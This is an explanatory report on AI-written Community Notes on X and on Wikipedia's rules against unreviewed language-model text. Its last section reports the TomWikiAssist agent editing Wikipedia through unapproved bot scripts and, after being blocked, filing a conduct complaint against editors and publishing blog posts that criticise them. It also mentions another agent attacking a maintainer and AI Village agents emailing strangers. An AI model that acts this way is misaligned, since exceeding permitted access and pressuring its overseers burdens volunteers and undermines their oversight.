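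One of these checks compares the post's images with screenshots of the cited sources. Most of the others predict whether raters will approve the note, so they could let through a false note that is persuasive enough to fool raters too.

### How AI notes compare with human ones

AI notes quickly became common. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues report that in June X's own AI writer alone produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown.

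*AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the R Street Institute, a think tank, found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones in data from September 2025 to March 2026. The two rates are not directly comparable, because people can write notes on any post, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned. Obscure posts attract few raters, so good notes on them may never get a verdict.

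Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, avoided part of this problem by running their own AI writer for three months and comparing its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. They found the reverse, with X showing 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of the gap. The AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so where a post had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes.

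To remove the effect of timing, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 for helpfulness and human notes 0.18. This small but real advantage seems to come from style and sources. Raters more often credited the AI notes with good sources and less often called them biased. Among critical ratings, they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%).

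The AI's clearest weakness was judging whether a post needed a note. Critical raters chose "not needed" for 36.6% of AI notes, compared with 25.7% of human ones, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion. R Street Institute found the same pattern across all AI writers. Automated checks for links and tone can't catch unneeded notes, because these may still be accurate.

Asking volunteers to improve AI drafts has worked less well than asking them to approve or reject finished notes. X has tried "collaborative notes", which an AI revises in response to suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found that 1.8% of these were rated helpful, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The collaborative notes attracted a median of five raters each, too few for most to have a chance of being rated helpful. However, 76.5% of the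 posts concerned had no other proposed note, so many would otherwise have had no correction.

### Speed and the supply of raters

AI has made writing notes faster but has shortened the wait for a verdict much less. Among notes that received a verdict, R Street Institute found a median wait of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones. Bertani and colleagues cite an estimate that half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. So even if an AI writes its note the moment a post appears, roughly half of the reposting may be over before readers see the note.

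Most notes never get a verdict. Miller and colleagues say a note effectively needs ten ratings before X can show it, and 54% of undecided notes had fewer. R Street Institute projects that X would have shown about 6,200 more AI notes if volunteers had rated all 7,040 that were short of ratings. This projection is probably too high, because it assumes the notes short of ratings were as good as the others, and volunteers may skip notes they find unhelpful.

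The shortage of raters is worse in small languages. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X showed 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide. The Greek figure rose to 11.68% after they adjusted for the number of ratings, so the gap came from a lack of raters rather than from worse notes.

The growth in AI-written notes appears to be lowering the share that volunteers approve. In February 2026 all AI writers together produced 8,109 notes. In four weeks of June, X's writer alone submitted notes on about 38,700 posts, and volunteers approved notes on roughly 9% of them, half the rate R Street Institute had measured for AI notes earlier. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since X's writer covers more doubtful posts and some of the June notes were still waiting for ratings. The total number of notes shown still rose, and Miller and colleagues report that X was showing 86%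 more a day in September 2026 than a year earlier.

X tries to use its raters' time sparingly. Its AI writer checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings if approval looks unlikely. This helps explain how it produced 41% of the notes while using only 22% of the ratings. It also means that a model sometimes ends the review early on the basis of a few ratings.

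The number of raters may not keep up with AI-written notes. Before X let AI write notes, people had begun asking Grok to check posts. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who estimated that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell after Grok arrived. But R Street Institute found that people kept writing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output was growing, so there was no sign that AI was driving human writers away.

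### What the volunteers' time is worth

The R Street Institute counted 304 volunteer ratings for every AI note that X showed, compared with 908 for every human one. It estimates that each rating takes 90 seconds, so volunteers spent nearly eight hours for every AI note shown. Popular posts attract hundreds of raters, so much of this time was more than X needed for a decision, but the review still demanded far more of volunteers than of the operator.

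R Street Institute values the work AI writers did over seven months at $577,000 to $3.4 million, based on an editor's hourly rate. That range corresponds to 20 minutes to two hours of work on every AI note, including the 82% that X did not show. For the notes X did show, the same method gives about $104,000 to $625,000. The institute values the time volunteers spent rating AI notes at $646,500, which is more than even the highest estimate for having editors write the notes that X showed.

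The programme may still be worthwhile, because a correction seen by a million people may be worth far more than an editor's fee. The volunteers also choose to take part, unlike the strangers whom AI Village's agents emailed. But they do nearly all of the checking, while X and the other operators get the finished notes.

Proposed notes can also spread before X has decided on them, because contributors can already see them. In November 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review described a false note about MSNBC's footage of a protest. A screenshot of the note spread before enough people had rated it, and led to public accusations that the broadcaster had manipulated its coverage. The same could happen to any note drafted by AI. X could reduce the risk by stamping "unapproved" across every proposed note, so that screenshots would show the warning.

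### Wikipedia's rules on unreviewed text

Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, but a person must approve and supervise them, according to *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*. Language models created a different problem, because anyone with an ordinary account could paste in a complete article from a chatbot. Deleting a bad article normally involved a week of discussion, which could take several volunteers far longer than the article had taken to produce.

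In August 2025 Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete some AI-generated pages without that discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes an editor who explained that deletion had to be as quick as generation. The rule is titled "LLM-generated pages without human review", and it relies on two main signs:

- The page contains text meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or "as a large language model".
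- The page has invented or irrelevant citations. Slashdot's summary of the article gives the example of a computer science page that cites research on beetles.

Both are signs that nobody read the text or checked its sources, which is easier to establish than whether a machine wrote it. Anyone who had read the page would have removed the chatbot's greeting. Editors also list weaker signs, such as too many dashes, frequent use of "moreover" and promotional words like "breathtaking". *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* notes that these can't justify quick deletion on their own, because many people write that way.

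The rule should therefore have a low false-stop rate, but its catch rate is probably modest. A user who deletes the greeting and leaves the false claims passes the first test. Irrelevant citations take longer to spot, because somebody has to open them. If an AI-written article has ten citations and each takes three minutes to check, checking fifty articles a day would take 25 hours of volunteers' time. Deleting them would take less than an hour if each contained an obvious greeting.

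Wikipedia went further on 20 March 2026, when it banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text, with two exemptions, one for translations, as reported in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook*. By June it also had a procedure for people who had repeatedly used AI. Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* allows other editors to undo such a person's changes to existing pages without reviewing each one. Pages the person wrote almost alone can go through a special deletion process.

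Anyone who wants the text back must first check that the sources are reliable and support it, decide whether it belongs in the article and fix its tone. This returns the work of reviewing the text to the people who want to keep it. Matplotlib's rule that a person must be able to explain AI-assisted code has a similar purpose. However, volunteers will sometimes remove accurate text, and it may stay out because nobody cares enough to check it.

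### An agent that edited Wikipedia

The stricter ban came soon after editors discovered an agent editing the site. An account called TomWikiAssist began editing in the first week of March 2026. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of Covexent, ran the agent, and that it researched and wrote new articles autonomously. One of the articles was about Constitutional AI, a method of training language models.

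Volunteers blocked the agent's account for running bot scripts without approval. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that the agent wrote on its blog after the block that it had chosen the articles itself and that its edits "cited verifiable sources". The block didn't depend on whether that was true. The approval rule let editors stop the agent without checking every sentence it had written.

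Editors still had a long discussion about how to handle the account, according to Gizmodo, and The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent filed a conduct complaint against some of them. Its blog posts also criticised the editors, much as MJ Rathbun had attacked a maintainer a few weeks earlier. The evidence of human involvement is better in this case, since Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* says that a human operator directed the protest posts. The agent may have chosen its articles alone, but the posts are poor evidence of how agents behave when nobody is directing them.

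The editor who blocked the account told ForkLog that Wikipedia had been lucky because this bot operated openly, while others have a reason to hide that they are bots. X has less of this problem with its official AI writers because they submit notes through a separate interface that labels each note and limits how many they can send. Wikipedia's ban gives honest operators a reason to stop, but volunteers still have to find any text that dishonest operators post through ordinary accounts.
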